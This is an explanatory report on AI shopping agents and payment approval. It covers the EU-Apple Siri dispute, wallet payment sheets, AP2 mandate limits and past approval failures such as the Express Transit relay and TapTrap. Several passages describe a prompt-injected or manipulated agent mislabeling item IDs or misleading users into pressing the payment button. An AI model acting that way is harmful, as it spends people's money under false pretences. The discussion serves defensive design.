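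The Commission disputes nearly all of this. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the decision to hold back Siri AI "Apple's and Apple's only", PYMNTS reported. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, he said that Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months instead of looking for a way to comply, and that this was "not an option".

In its *EU Citizens Q&A*, the European Commission writes that Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply with the law, and that an exemption might have strengthened Apple's position in a new market before rivals could enter it. It also writes that other assistants would need the user's consent to get access. In its general explanation of the law, it adds that a company may take security measures if they are strictly necessary, proportionate and properly justified.

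The two sides also disagree about how much Apple had offered. According to a Financial Times report quoted by Gruber (2026), who writes Daring Fireball, Apple first proposed the intermediary in November 2025 but hadn't built it by July 2026 and wanted assurances before starting. A Commission official told the newspaper that Apple had supplied only a general concept. Gruber gives Apple's account more weight because the company spoke on the record. He says Apple sent a team with engineers to Brussels and was in effect told to build the system first and find out afterwards whether it complied. He thinks Apple could reasonably refuse to do up to two years of work on those terms.

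Apple's worry about being refused after doing the work seems fair. So does the Commission's worry that 18 months is a long head start in such a fast-changing market. Nobody outside the talks can judge whether the proposal was detailed enough to approve without seeing it.

The talks continued on 30 June, when Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, spoke by video (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*).

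On 16 July, the European Commission announced binding measures requiring Google to give competing AI services equal access to Android features (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). The measures cover 11 features, including actions across apps. Google must make most of the changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027, BTW Media reports. The Commission's earlier description of the proposed measures gave ordering food as an example of what a rival assistant should be able to do.

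The final measures leave Google some control. Five features are restricted to assistants that pass Google's certification scheme, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), which describes this as a shift towards flexibility since the April draft. Certification could keep out careless or malicious assistants, but it also lets Google judge its own competitors, which is much of what the law is meant to prevent. Gruber doubts that Apple would ever accept for iOS what the Commission has demanded for Android.

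Apple released its major software updates on 14 September, but Siri AI remained unavailable in Europe. Van Genabith (2026) reports in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* that in early October the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman considered a delay of about five months the best case. Both see the delay as an attempt to pressure the Commission. A week later, Apple wrote that it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward. Schwuchow (2026) notes in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* that the tone was milder than in June.

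On 2 November, mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) described the outlook as apparently "optimistic". It still called Apple's legal argument a pretext, because Apple could offer Siri AI in Europe without some of its features, as Google does with Gemini. This is weak evidence of a settlement, and no launch on European iPhones accompanied the report.

The two positions may be closer on purchases than they seem. Access to other apps would let an outside assistant fill a cart and open an Apple Pay sheet, but not press the side button. Apple could require the same sheet and press whether Siri AI or a rival had done the shopping. That rule would treat competitors equally and be easy to justify on security grounds, so it seems likely to satisfy the DMA, though the Commission hasn't ruled on it.

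Apple's warning about purchases matters more for shops that hold a saved card, because control of the shop's app might be enough to spend money without going through Apple Pay. This risk would apply to any assistant that can act across apps, including Siri AI.

### Which shopping services lead to a wallet sheet?

A service can accept Apple Pay or Google Pay without using the payment sheet to confirm purchases, so the wallet's logo doesn't reliably show whether the sheet is used for confirmation. The main services differ in who shows the final screen.

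| Service | Who asks for the final approval | Does an Apple Pay or Google Pay sheet appear? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, when it sends the buyer to a merchant | The merchant's checkout | Yes, if the shop offers it and the buyer chooses it |
| ChatGPT Wallet | OpenAI, with a check such as Face ID | No, OpenAI shows its own approval screen |
| Browser agents in Shopify's checkout | The shopper has to agree before the agent places the order | Possibly, if the shopper pays with a wallet |
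| Google's "Buy for me" | Google, on a review page before the agent goes to the shop | No, although the payment uses Google Pay |
| Checkout in Gemini and AI Mode | Google, on its own checkout page | No, the page uses a card stored in Google Wallet |

OpenAI has changed its approach more than once. In September 2025, it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from some merchants without leaving ChatGPT. In March 2026, it moved away from this and towards merchants' own checkouts. ChatGPT could still help someone find the headphones, but they would then buy them on the shop's page.

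That change made wallet sheets more useful. A buyer who follows a link to Northside Audio sees the product page and the cart, both from the shop. If they choose Apple Pay, the sheet shows the total and the payee from a second source, and they press the button last. The buyer also does more of the work this way, which is presumably why companies keep trying to shorten the process.

ChatGPT Wallet then moved the approval back to OpenAI's own screen. Face ID on that screen differs from an Apple Pay approval because an iPhone app can request a face check without the double press. The check confirms to the app only that the phone recognised its owner.

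Google is also trying to make its wallet a larger part of browsing. PYMNTS's *Google's Agentic Wallet* describes how Chrome can now fill in travel document and booking details from Google Wallet, as well as card details, and treats cross-device verification as part of the same plan. If Google connects that verification to its shopping agents, buyers could approve a Gemini purchase on their phone, which would send the bank a device cryptogram. Google's documents currently describe the feature only for desktop checkout.

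## Can one confirmation cover purchases made while the person is away?

A double press on an iPhone expires if the payment isn't complete within 60 seconds, so it can't cover a purchase that has to wait hours for a lower price. Suppose the headphones cost $95 today and the person wants them only if they drop below $80. The price might fall at three in the morning, and the sale might end before the person wakes up.

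When a price drops, Google's "Buy for me" sends a notification and waits for a tap, so it can't buy anything while the person is asleep. Buying without that wait requires permission in advance. Apple Pay users can give that permission to a shop through a merchant token, a stored payment credential that the shop can charge again. AP2, the standard for purchases by agents, lets the person give permission to the agent instead, as a signed list of limits.

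### Permission for a shop to charge later

The person sets up a merchant token by approving an ordinary payment sheet, with the usual press and face check. Later charges need neither. PXP's *Recurring payments*, a payment company's guide for merchants, describes three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Typical use | What the sheet can show | What the shop does afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring | A subscription | The regular price, how often it is due and any trial period | Charges the card at intervals |
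| Automatic reload | A gift card or transit card | The top-up amount and the balance that triggers it | Charges the card when the balance runs low |
| Deferred | A hotel booking or a pre-order | Details of the later payment | Charges the card at a later date |

The shop can also put its terms and conditions on the sheet. The later amounts don't have to be known in advance. Apple's examples are a utility bill that varies with consumption and a meal delivery service whose price and frequency can both change.

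The token works only for one merchant, so another shop shouldn't be able to use it. But the shop supplies the price, frequency and reload threshold shown on the sheet, and Apple doesn't say whether anyone rejects a later charge that differs from them. If a gym's sheet showed $30 a month and the gym then charged $45, the card issuer might decline the payment for its own reasons, but Apple doesn't describe the $30 as a cap. It is safer to treat these figures as the shop's promise than as an enforced limit.

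People can manage their merchant tokens in Apple's Wallet app, where shops can add information about past and upcoming payments. A shop can also ask Apple's servers to invalidate a token it no longer needs. Removing the card from an old iPhone doesn't cancel the payment arrangement. Stripe's *Apple Pay merchant tokens* explains that Apple Pay normally creates a card number for one device, and that this number may stop working when the customer replaces the device. A merchant token keeps working, which helps customers who want to keep a subscription but means that those who thought they had ended it may still be charged. If the card network doesn't support merchant tokens, Apple issues a device token instead.

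A deferred payment would work for the headphones if Northside Audio had sold out. The person could approve $78 now, and the shop could charge it when new stock arrived. A deferred payment would work less well if the person were waiting for a price drop, because the shop would have to agree to watch its own price for the buyer.

Apple Pay's deferred payments are even less suited to a choice between two shops. In the Apple developer forum thread *ApplePay deferred payments*, distantsuns asked whether one approval could cover deferred payments to a group of stores. An Apple engineer recommended merchant tokens, which each merchant has to support, but didn't say that one approval would be enough. Even if it were, each shop would hold its own permission, and neither would know whether the other had already sold the person the item.

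Merchant tokens also weren't designed to control agents. If an agent can order from a meal delivery account that charges a merchant token, it can spend money without a new button press, much as it could with a saved card.

### Permission for the agent to buy

AP2 records the person's permission in mandates, which the agent presents to buy something. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two types. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while the Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the card network, the merchant's payment processor and the credential provider (the wallet or other service that supplies the card credential).

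Either mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate authorises one finished order at one exact price. An open mandate sets limits within which the agent may complete an order later.

When the person is present, they see the finished order on the Trusted Surface, a screen that AP2 requires to be run by ordinary code. The merchant has already signed the order, so the description of the goods doesn't come from the agent. The person approves the order, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the Trusted Surface signs two closed mandates. Both contain a hash of the order, so they no longer match it if it changes afterwards.

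When the person will be away, the process is different:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the person wants and drafts the limits.
2. The Trusted Surface displays the limits, checks who the person is and produces signed open mandates. These include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's private key.
3. The agent later finds an order that seems to fit, and the merchant signs the order.
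4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order with its own key, and presents them with the open ones.
5. The merchant checks the goods against the open Checkout Mandate. The credential provider and, where applicable, the card network check the payment against the open Payment Mandate.

In both modes, the merchant and the credential provider receive closed mandates for one exact order. If the person was away, the agent signed those mandates, and the person's consent is only as specific as the limits they approved earlier.

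#### Who holds the signing key

AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two arrangements for signing mandates. In the first, an outside issuer that the merchant trusts, such as a bank, gives the person's wallet a digital credential, and the wallet signs mandates with the credential's key. In the second, the company that provides the agent shows the limits on its own Trusted Surface and signs with its own key, so the person doesn't need one. The company must prevent the agent from reaching its key.

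The second arrangement is simpler but gives weaker evidence, because it shows only that the agent's company recorded the person's consent. The company's signature would be valid even if its screen had a bug. Merchants also have to decide whether to trust each company that provides agents.

AP2 doesn't require a physical button, a Secure Enclave or a trusted display for either arrangement. The Trusted Surface can be a wallet, a bank's app, a browser, the phone's own platform or a non-AI part of the shopping app. The documentation mentions keys in certified hardware only as something future versions could explore. A phone maker could build a Trusted Surface with protection as strong as Android Protected Confirmation, but another company could use an ordinary screen and a fingerprint. Apple doesn't say that its payment sheet can sign an AP2 mandate.

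#### The agent writes the first draft

The agent drafts the limits even when the Trusted Surface displays them. This matters because the merchant compares only item IDs when it checks an order. According to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, an open mandate lists each acceptable item with a title and an ID, which is often the shop's stock code.

A manipulated agent could pair the ID of a refurbished model with the title "New wireless headphones". The Trusted Surface might show the false title, and the person might approve it. The refurbished headphones would then pass the merchant's check because their ID was on the list. AP2 doesn't describe a step for comparing the titles with the shop's catalogue. A wallet could do this by looking up each ID with the shop before showing the list.

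AP2's sample code for a wallet request leaves a similar gap. The request, for a $150 Holland Lop rabbit, contains the text for the confirmation screen in one block and the mandates in another, and the agent assembles both. AP2 makes the Trusted Surface responsible for displaying the contents of the mandates, but a wallet that built its screen only from the display text could show a rabbit while signing for something else. The wallet should therefore build the description from the mandates, or at least check the display text against them.

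### Headphones for under $80

Suppose the person tells the agent, "Buy me one pair of new wireless headphones for under $80 from Northside Audio or Eastgate Sound, within seven days." AP2 can express most of this request as rules that ordinary code can check.

| Part of the request | Rule in the mandate | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | A quantity of 1 | The merchant |
| Wireless headphones | A list of acceptable item IDs | The merchant |
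| New | No rule of its own | Nobody, unless new and used pairs have different IDs |
| Under $80 | A maximum of 7,999 cents | The credential provider and the card network |
| Two named shops | Lists of allowed merchants and payees | The merchant, the credential provider and the card network |
| Within seven days | An expiry date | Everyone who verifies the mandates |

The item rule needs particular products, and a merchant's software can't look up a category like "wireless headphones" in the mandate. The agent therefore has to do some shopping before the person approves anything. It might list three models at each shop, and the person could remove any they dislike. An open mandate could also leave out the item rule, but then the agent could buy anything the two shops sell for under $80.

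AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents and allows purchases at exactly that price, so a maximum of 8,000 would allow a purchase at $80. However, the page's example gives the maximum as 100.50, which can't be a whole number of cents. If one program wrote 8,000 to mean cents and another read it as dollars, the limit would be $8,000. Both programs need to use the same unit before anyone relies on the limit.

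Seven days is also long by AP2's standards. Its documentation recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the task, and its sample mandate for a pair of sneakers lasts one hour. Waiting for a sale takes longer than an hour, but a longer period also leaves more time for prices and product listings to change, or for the person to change their mind.

#### $79 plus $15 shipping

AP2 handles this case well. The price rule applies to the final payment of $94, so the credential provider should refuse to release the card credential even if the agent misses the shipping charge or misreports it. A person who had been told "$79" might press the button to confirm a payment sheet without reading the new total.

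The item rule adds some protection against extras, such as the $12 protection plan that could pass the price check in "Buy for me". If the shop adds the plan as a separate item, it isn't on the list, so the merchant should reject the order even when the total is under $80. A shop could still avoid the item rule by calling the $12 a fee.

#### A refurbished pair for $65

The result depends on whether the shop gives refurbished headphones their own ID. If it does, and the agent left that ID off the list, the order fails. If new and refurbished headphones share an ID and the shop records their condition elsewhere, the order passes. AP2 lets developers define new rules, so a shop and a wallet could agree on one for condition. A merchant that doesn't recognise the rule must treat it as failed, which is safe but could block legitimate orders until enough shops support the rule.

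The merchant also checks the item rule on its own sales. The credential provider checks the amount and the payee, but AP2 normally hides the cart's contents from it to protect the person's privacy. A dishonest merchant could therefore ignore the item rule and still collect $65. Its signed order would be useful evidence if it described the goods accurately, but wouldn't settle who bears the loss.

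#### Two purchases at $40

If the agent puts two $40 pairs in one cart, the order breaks the quantity and price rules. If it buys one pair from each shop, each order satisfies every limit when checked on its own, and Northside has no reason to know about the Eastgate order.

AP2 forbids the agent to present the same open mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* makes the unpredictable part of the agent, in practice the language model, responsible for following this rule, and requires that the model be unable to tamper with the receipts. AP2 also suggests, as one possible design, that ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping purchases, but they don't have to. A wallet that handles both payments is best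 placed to stop the second one, and it seems clearly right to do so when the mandate is for a single purchase.

AP2 also has a budget rule for mandates that an agent may use repeatedly. Earlier payments count toward the budget, so a budget of $79.99 would allow the first $40 purchase and block the second. A budget of $80 would allow both, because the total may equal the maximum. The person asked for one pair, and a spending limit alone can't express that.

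### Limits in Google's Universal Cart

Google's Universal Cart, which can hold items from several retailers, is a natural place for preset limits. Someone could fill it with products they want and let Google buy each one when its price falls far enough. According to AP2's documentation, merchants selling through Gemini and AI Mode can add AP2 to their checkout if they want agents to buy while the user is away. The documentation says people are expected to delegate purchases this way "in the near future" but doesn't describe the screen where a Google user would set the limits.

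The limits are harder to apply when a cart spans several shops. Under AP2's item rule, an agent can't split one open Checkout Mandate across several checkouts. If the cart held headphones from Northside and a case from another retailer, the agent would need a separate Checkout Mandate and Payment Mandate for each order, because a Payment Mandate has to refer to the checkout it pays for.

The budget rule adds up payments under one Payment Mandate, so it wouldn't enforce a $100 limit on the whole cart. Google could divide the $100 between the shops in advance, which is inflexible, or keep its own running total. The person would then depend on Google's software to enforce the limit that probably matters most to them.

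### Signed limits as a common standard

Google no longer develops AP2 alone. On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that its Payments Technical Working Group would develop standards for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and a Mastercard framework called Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group, which is encouraging because mandates are much more useful if card networks check them. Apple isn't among the chairs or the companies quoted in the announcement, so there is no sign there that people will be able to approve mandates with Apple's button.

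*Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification that Mastercard developed with Google, defines a format for recording what the person allowed. A key on the person's device signs the limits, which are valid for between 24 hours and 30 days, so the seven-day headphones request would fit. When the agent buys something, it signs a second record, valid for about five minutes, with separate parts for the merchant and the payment network. Anyone with the right parts can check that the purchase stayed within the limits. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that coordinates permission and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it.

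The format gives better evidence of who set the limits than an AP2 mandate signed by the agent's company, as long as the person's key is well protected. It is no better at preventing the agent from buying refurbished headphones, even if the record contains the word "new". Mastercard distinguishes limits that software can enforce, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptions that are only informational, such as product name, brand, colour and size.

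Card issuers also need a way to see these records. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has released a draft framework for sharing it and asked for comments. Until issuers receive this information, a bank deciding whether to approve a $78 charge may not know that the person set a limit.

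### One careful approval or one for every payment?

The best argument for approving limits in advance is that the person can do it when they have time to think. They know what they want, nothing is about to sell out, and one careful reading can cover a week of searching by the agent. Without preset limits, someone whose agent makes 30 small purchases a month would face 30 payment sheets and would probably soon stop reading them, whereas software will correctly check every price against the limit.

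Limits also cap the damage when an agent goes wrong. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text takes over an agent's instructions. With the headphones mandate, a hijacked agent could waste up to $79.99 at one of two shops, or about twice that if nobody blocked a second purchase. Most people could accept that risk, especially if the shops accept returns.

The argument for approving each payment is that the person sees the actual order. A person who sets limits in advance can only imagine which orders might satisfy them, and may forget to rule out refurbished headphones. Their circumstances can also change, such as when a friend gives them headphones before the agent buys a pair. AP2 recommends that agents let people manage active mandates and notify them of purchases, but that helps only if the person remembers the mandate exists.

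Someone approving each payment on today's wallet sheets might not catch the refurbished pair either, because the sheets usually don't name the product. An open mandate with exact item IDs might do better in this case, if someone reliable had checked the titles.

Advance approval is reasonable for cheap, returnable goods when the person has chosen the exact product and the shops. It is much less reasonable for a request such as "find me something nice for under $500", where software can check only the price. For a purchase like that, a person needs to review the finished order.

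An agent can combine the two approaches. If a merchant or credential provider can't tell whether an order satisfies the limits, AP2 lets it return an error that brings the person back to approve the finished order. Northside could do this if its only headphones under $80 were refurbished and the mandate didn't mention condition. The approval request would reach the person's phone at three in the morning, and they might sleep through it and miss the sale, but the agent wouldn't buy the wrong pair.

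## When have wallet payments gone through without informed approval?

Bringing the person back to approve a finished order, as AP2 allows, helps only if they know what they are approving. Phones and banks have allowed many payments that the person did not knowingly approve. In some cases the person did nothing, and in others they gave a genuine fingerprint, password or tap for a different reason.

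| Case | What the person did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Visa cards in Apple's Express Transit mode | Nothing | A deliberate act, and a check of who was present |
| Fitness apps on older iPhones, 2018 | Scanned a finger to see diet advice | An intention to buy |
| Children's in-app purchases, before the 2014 settlement | Typed a password, sometimes just to install a game | Details of the charge, or the account holder |
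| TapTrap on Android, 2025 | Tapped one screen while another received the tap | A view of what the tap would do |
| Altered transfers in banking experiments | Confirmed a payment to the wrong account | Attention to the details on display |

None of these cases involved an AI agent, and most didn't involve a wallet's payment sheet, so some apply to agent checkouts more than others.

### A locked iPhone that paid £1,000

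Since iOS 12.3 (May 2019), Apple's Express Transit mode has let people pay at ticket gates without unlocking their iPhone. *Practical EMV relay protection* (Radu, Chothia and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to use this mode for payments at ordinary shop terminals. The researchers used equipment that imitated a London ticket gate and relayed messages between the phone and a shop's card reader, changing some of them. The phone stayed locked and its owner didn't have to touch it. The researchers tested payments of up to £1,000 and reported that the method worked for any amount.

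This didn't defeat the double press, because Express Transit skips that step by design. Apple's certificates don't cover the mode either.

The flaw affected Visa cards on iPhones. With a Mastercard, a locked iPhone would pay only a terminal registered to a transport company. One likely reason is that Mastercard's system sends the phone a code for the type of merchant and includes that code in the payment cryptogram, whereas Visa's sends the code only to the bank and the card network. Samsung's protection was simpler. A locked Samsung phone would approve only payments of zero, so an attacker couldn't use it to buy anything in a shop. The transport company charged for the journey afterwards.

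Apple and Visa each thought the other should fix the problem. Apple suggested to the researchers that Visa add fraud checks on the type of merchant and on data the phone sends with the payment. Visa replied that the problem didn't affect Samsung Pay, so Apple should change Apple Pay. Publicly, Apple called it "a concern with a Visa system", and Visa said such attacks were impractical outside a laboratory, according to the BBC's *Researchers find Apple Pay, Visa contactless hack*. Radu and colleagues modelled both proposals with software for checking security protocols and found that either one would limit the attack.

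Visa's point about practicality is reasonable, since the attacker needs special equipment close to the phone. That makes large-scale fraud unlikely, but it is less of an obstacle for someone who has stolen the phone.

Neither company had fixed the flaw when the paper appeared. According to the researchers' page, *Apple Pay in Transit Mode*, it was still present in 2024, though one of the companies may have fixed it in the roughly two years since. In a University of Birmingham statement, Chothia advised iPhone owners to check whether they have a Visa card set up for transit payments and to disable it if they do.

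An agent in a browser can't use this method, which needs a contactless reader near the phone, but the case shows the risk of allowing exceptions to approval. If agents make many small purchases, wallet companies will be tempted to let the smallest ones through without a button press. An attacker would then try to make a large purchase look like a small one, much as the researchers made a shop look like a ticket gate. Samsung's approach would protect users better than Apple's did here, because the phone itself limits the amount instead of relying on another company to notice that something is wrong.

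### A fingerprint for diet advice

In 2018, two iPhone apps called "Fitness Balance app" and "Calories Tracker app" asked new users to scan a finger to see their personal diet recommendations. Once the finger was on the sensor, a payment request for $99.99, $119.99 or €139.99 appeared for about a second, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Scam iOS apps promise fitness, steal money instead* (2018), published by the security company ESET. If the person had a card connected to their Apple account, the fingerprint approved the charge.

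People who refused the scan saw another message with a "Continue" button, and pressing it made the app try again. The fitness app had an average rating of 4.3 stars and at least 18 mostly positive reviews, which may well have been fake. Apple removed both apps after victims reported them. WeLiveSecurity doesn't say how many victims there were or how much they lost in total.

These were App Store charges, not Apple Pay purchases from a shop, but the weakness was in the touch gesture. The right person deliberately touched the sensor without meaning to buy anything, and the price wasn't on the screen when they decided to touch it.

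Requiring a separate double press helps considerably, because a finger already resting on a sensor or a face already in front of the camera no longer completes the payment. WeLiveSecurity noted that the iPhone X, which replaced the fingerprint sensor with Face ID and a double press, protected its owners from this scam. The request also stays on the screen until the person presses the button, which gives them more time to see the price.

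Requiring a double-press of the side button isn't a complete defence, since a dishonest app could tell people to double-press it to see their results. Someone who did so while a payment sheet was open would approve the payment while trying to see those results. This is harder to do than the fingerprint trick because the sheet is in plain view and many people associate the double-press with paying.

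An AI agent is well placed to supply such a reason, though, because people expect it to tell them what to do next. A manipulated agent could say that the press confirms a delivery address. On devices that still use Touch ID, a wallet could reduce the risk of the original trick by ignoring any finger that was already on the sensor when the sheet appeared.

### A password that covered fifteen minutes

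In January 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Apple over purchases children made inside games. The FTC's *Complaint* describes one screen with the price and a separate screen for the parent's approval.

When a child tried to get something like virtual treats for a game character, a pop-up showed the item and its price, and the child could clear it by pressing "Buy". In many cases, a second box then asked for the password to the parent's iTunes account. This box contained nothing about a charge, so a parent who took the phone at that point saw only a password request.

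After the parent typed the password, Apple also often didn't ask for it again for fifteen minutes. During that time, the child could make any number of purchases by pressing "Buy". This could happen even when the parent had typed the password only to install the game.

Individual charges generally ranged from $0.99 to $99.99. One woman reported that her niece had spent $113.46 without knowing the password, and a parent found $2,600 in charges from the game Tap Pet Hotel. Apple had received at least tens of thousands of complaints since March 2011.

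Parents entered their password in the box deliberately, but without seeing the details of the purchase. During the window, the details were on the screen, but a child was reading them. In September 2013, Apple reversed the order, asking for the password first and then showing the price. The price now appeared at the moment of approval, but whoever was holding the phone could still press "Buy".

FTC Chair Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill argued in a joint statement that Apple could have prevented the unwanted purchases by adding a few words to a prompt it already showed. That seems right for parents who didn't know they were approving a charge. The added words would have helped less when a parent understood the first charge and then handed the phone back.

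The FTC approved the final order in March 2014 by three votes to one. Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million, without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which remains in force until at least March 2034, also defines the consent that Apple must obtain. The account holder has to take a clear action close to the activity that costs money, after Apple has plainly disclosed the following:

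- For a single charge, what the charge is for, the exact amount and the account that will pay.
- For future charges, which apps the consent covers and for how long, the account that will pay, and how to withdraw consent.

Apple must also design the request so that the person giving consent is reasonably likely to be the account holder.

The order covers only in-app charges that Apple bills to US customers, so it doesn't apply to headphones from Northside Audio. But its definition of informed approval requires more than an ordinary payment sheet provides, because Apple must disclose what the charge is for. Apple takes that description from the app's developer, which is a weakness the payment sheet shares.

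The fifteen-minute window is similar to the few minutes in which Google Pay may not repeat its identity check. An agent that could tap the sheet in that time would be in much the same position as the child. This is an inference from how the two systems work, not a reported incident.

### A tap that landed on another screen

Android phones usually play a short animation when moving from one screen to the next. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious app could abuse these animations so that someone taps what they see while a different, hidden screen receives the tap. The app needs no special permissions, and it can use the tap to gain access to sensitive data or even wipe the phone. Android's existing defences against apps that draw a window over another app didn't stop this attack because it doesn't use such a window.

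The researchers examined 99,705 apps from Google's Play Store and found that 76.3% were vulnerable, but they found no sign that any were using the technique against people. They also tested it on 20 participants, all of whom failed to notice at least one version of the attack. The sample was small, but the result is still fairly strong evidence that ordinary users can't be relied on to spot a hidden prompt.

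The attack worked on Android 15. Researchers presented the paper in August 2025. In December, Google's *Android Security Bulletin* (2025) listed a fix for CVE-2025-48621, a high-severity flaw in Android 13 to 16. The bulletin doesn't mention TapTrap, but this is very probably the flaw that Beer and colleagues found. OSV's *ASB-A-266433089* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes CVE-2025-48621 as a weakness in screen transitions that lets an attacker misdirect taps. Google later withdrew several other fixes from the bulletin but kept this one. Phones that don't receive the update remain exposed.

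It is unclear whether anyone could have hidden a Google Pay sheet in this way, and Google may block it. Purchases that need only a tap would be the most exposed. Requiring a fingerprint would make the attack harder, though the fitness apps showed that people will provide one if given a plausible reason. On an iPhone, someone tricked into a tap would still have no reason to double-press the side button.

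The usual advice to look carefully before approving doesn't help against TapTrap, because the tap goes to a screen the person can't see. Only the phone's software can fix that, by blocking taps on a payment sheet until the sheet is fully visible.

### Correct details that people missed

Better software can display the correct details, but people still have to notice when those details don't match what they intended. Researchers have tested whether people do so with bank transfers.

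*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) studied bank transfers that customers confirm through a separate channel. Participants used a simulated online bank. For each transfer, they received a text message with a code and the destination account number, and they had to copy the code into the website to approve the payment. The researchers secretly changed some account numbers, as malware on a customer's computer might. The text message showed the changed number, so anyone who compared it with the intended one could have stopped the transfer.

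Queensland University of Technology's *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007) reports that attacks that altered an account number succeeded 61% of the time when only one digit had changed, and 21% of the time when at least five had. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) gives the same percentages but describes the larger change as half the digits. Neither source gives the number of participants, so it's hard to judge how precise the figures are.

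These percentages don't apply directly to a payment sheet. Someone who remembers a price of $78 would notice "$98" more easily than a changed account number, which is long and means nothing to most people. A changed shop name is probably easier to notice too. But the experiment does show that putting correct details on a separate device isn't enough to ensure informed approval, because people can copy the code without checking what it approves.

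Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign*, found a different mistake. They asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices, using the confirmation method they each used with their own bank. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the recipient's account number and showed the false details on the bank's confirmation page. Many participants checked their device against that page instead of the original details, and the two matched because both showed the fraudulent account number.

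A person can check a payment carefully and still approve the wrong one if they compare it with the wrong thing. Much the same can happen with an agent. Suppose the agent reports that it has found headphones for $78 at Northside Audio, and the payment sheet then shows the same price and seller. The match can reassure the buyer even though it shows only that the sheet is consistent with the agent's report, and the headphones could still be refurbished.

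#### Making people look

Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016), in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, suggest that such errors happen partly because people tend to see what they expect to see. They designed a USB device that displays the account number and amount of a transfer and reads them aloud. In trials, users were less likely to accept a subtly altered transfer with a software version of the device than with devices that only displayed the details. The researchers acknowledge that people using their device can still approve a wrong payment.

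Many German banks use a handheld device on which customers type some of the transfer details a second time. The device calculates a code from what they type. If those details don't match the transfer the bank received, the code is wrong and the bank stops the payment. A typing mistake therefore blocks a payment, whereas a careless press of an "accept" button lets one through.

Having people type the payment details works only if they take them from a reliable source. Haupert and Gabert's participants might have copied the fraudulent account number from the screen, and the code would then have been valid. Similarly, asking someone to type "$78" before an agent's purchase would achieve little if they copied the amount from the agent's message.

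Alzomai and colleagues proposed having software do the comparison. The customer photographs the transfer on the computer screen, and the phone compares the text in the photograph with the bank's message. In a small trial, 12 people made 60 attempts, and the phone read the details correctly in 49. The 11 failures would have been a nuisance, but the method spares people long comparisons, which they do badly.

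In an agent checkout, software could make the comparisons that AP2's limits already handle well, such as price, quantity and shop. If people had to check only the product, they would be more likely to notice that the pair was refurbished.

### Prompts that become routine

A participant in an experiment sees a few payment requests in one sitting, while someone whose agent shops every day might see hundreds in a year, nearly all of them correct. If the agent gets one purchase in 100 wrong and the person is asked to approve 30 a month, they will see a wrong one about every three months. By then, they will have approved about 100 correct purchases without any benefit from reading the requests.

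Alzomai and colleagues thought that checking every transfer would become tedious and lead to apathy. That is plausible, but they measured errors in an experiment and did not study how the same people behave after months of prompts.

Browser warnings provide some evidence from everyday use. Alhanahnah and Chadwick cite a large study in which people continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. People heeded most of these warnings, more than the usual complaints about careless users might suggest.

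The rates also don't separate habit from other reasons to continue. For example, some people may have continued because they knew the site was safe. Browser warnings are also unusual and meant to stop people, whereas a payment sheet appears during a task they want to finish. People probably read payment sheets less carefully than warnings, especially after approving many of them, but these figures don't measure the difference.

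heise online's *Digital payment transactions* reports that only 16% of the scam victims in a German consumer survey recognised the scam after a warning message. Many consumers took such messages as a sign that they were doing everything correctly. The 16% figure probably understates how well warnings work, because people who heeded one and lost no money wouldn't be counted as victims. The misunderstanding matters more for agent purchases, because a person could take a face check and a polished payment sheet as evidence that Apple or Google had examined the order, which neither company does.

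For that reason, adding a general warning to every agent purchase seems unlikely to help for long. A wallet could instead interrupt the person only when an order differs from their request or their usual purchases, for example because it comes from a new shop or includes an unexpected subscription. Each interruption would then give the person some information. To do this, the wallet would need reliable details of the order, and it would still miss a mistake that looked like a normal purchase.

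### When the buyer didn't choose the item

In the banking experiments, participants could check the payment against something fairly exact, which was an intended account number in AlZomai and colleagues' study and an invoice in Haupert and Gabert's. A person who asks an agent for "new wireless headphones under $80" has a price limit and a rough description, and may never have seen the model, the product page or the shop's name before the sheet appears.

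It's reasonable to infer that people who let an agent shop for them would miss more mistakes in the product than people who did their own shopping. Someone who spent twenty minutes comparing headphones would probably notice an unfamiliar model name, while someone who left the choice to an agent would expect one. The inference is weaker for the price, because both can compare $98 with an $80 limit.

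Some people may instead distrust an agent's choices and check them more carefully than their own, at least at first. None of the banking experiments tested this, because the participants didn't delegate the choice to anyone. The 2026 experiments by Kodathala and colleagues and by Irshad and colleagues involved AI agents but used simulated approvers, so they provide little evidence of how often a tired or hurried person would catch a mistake.

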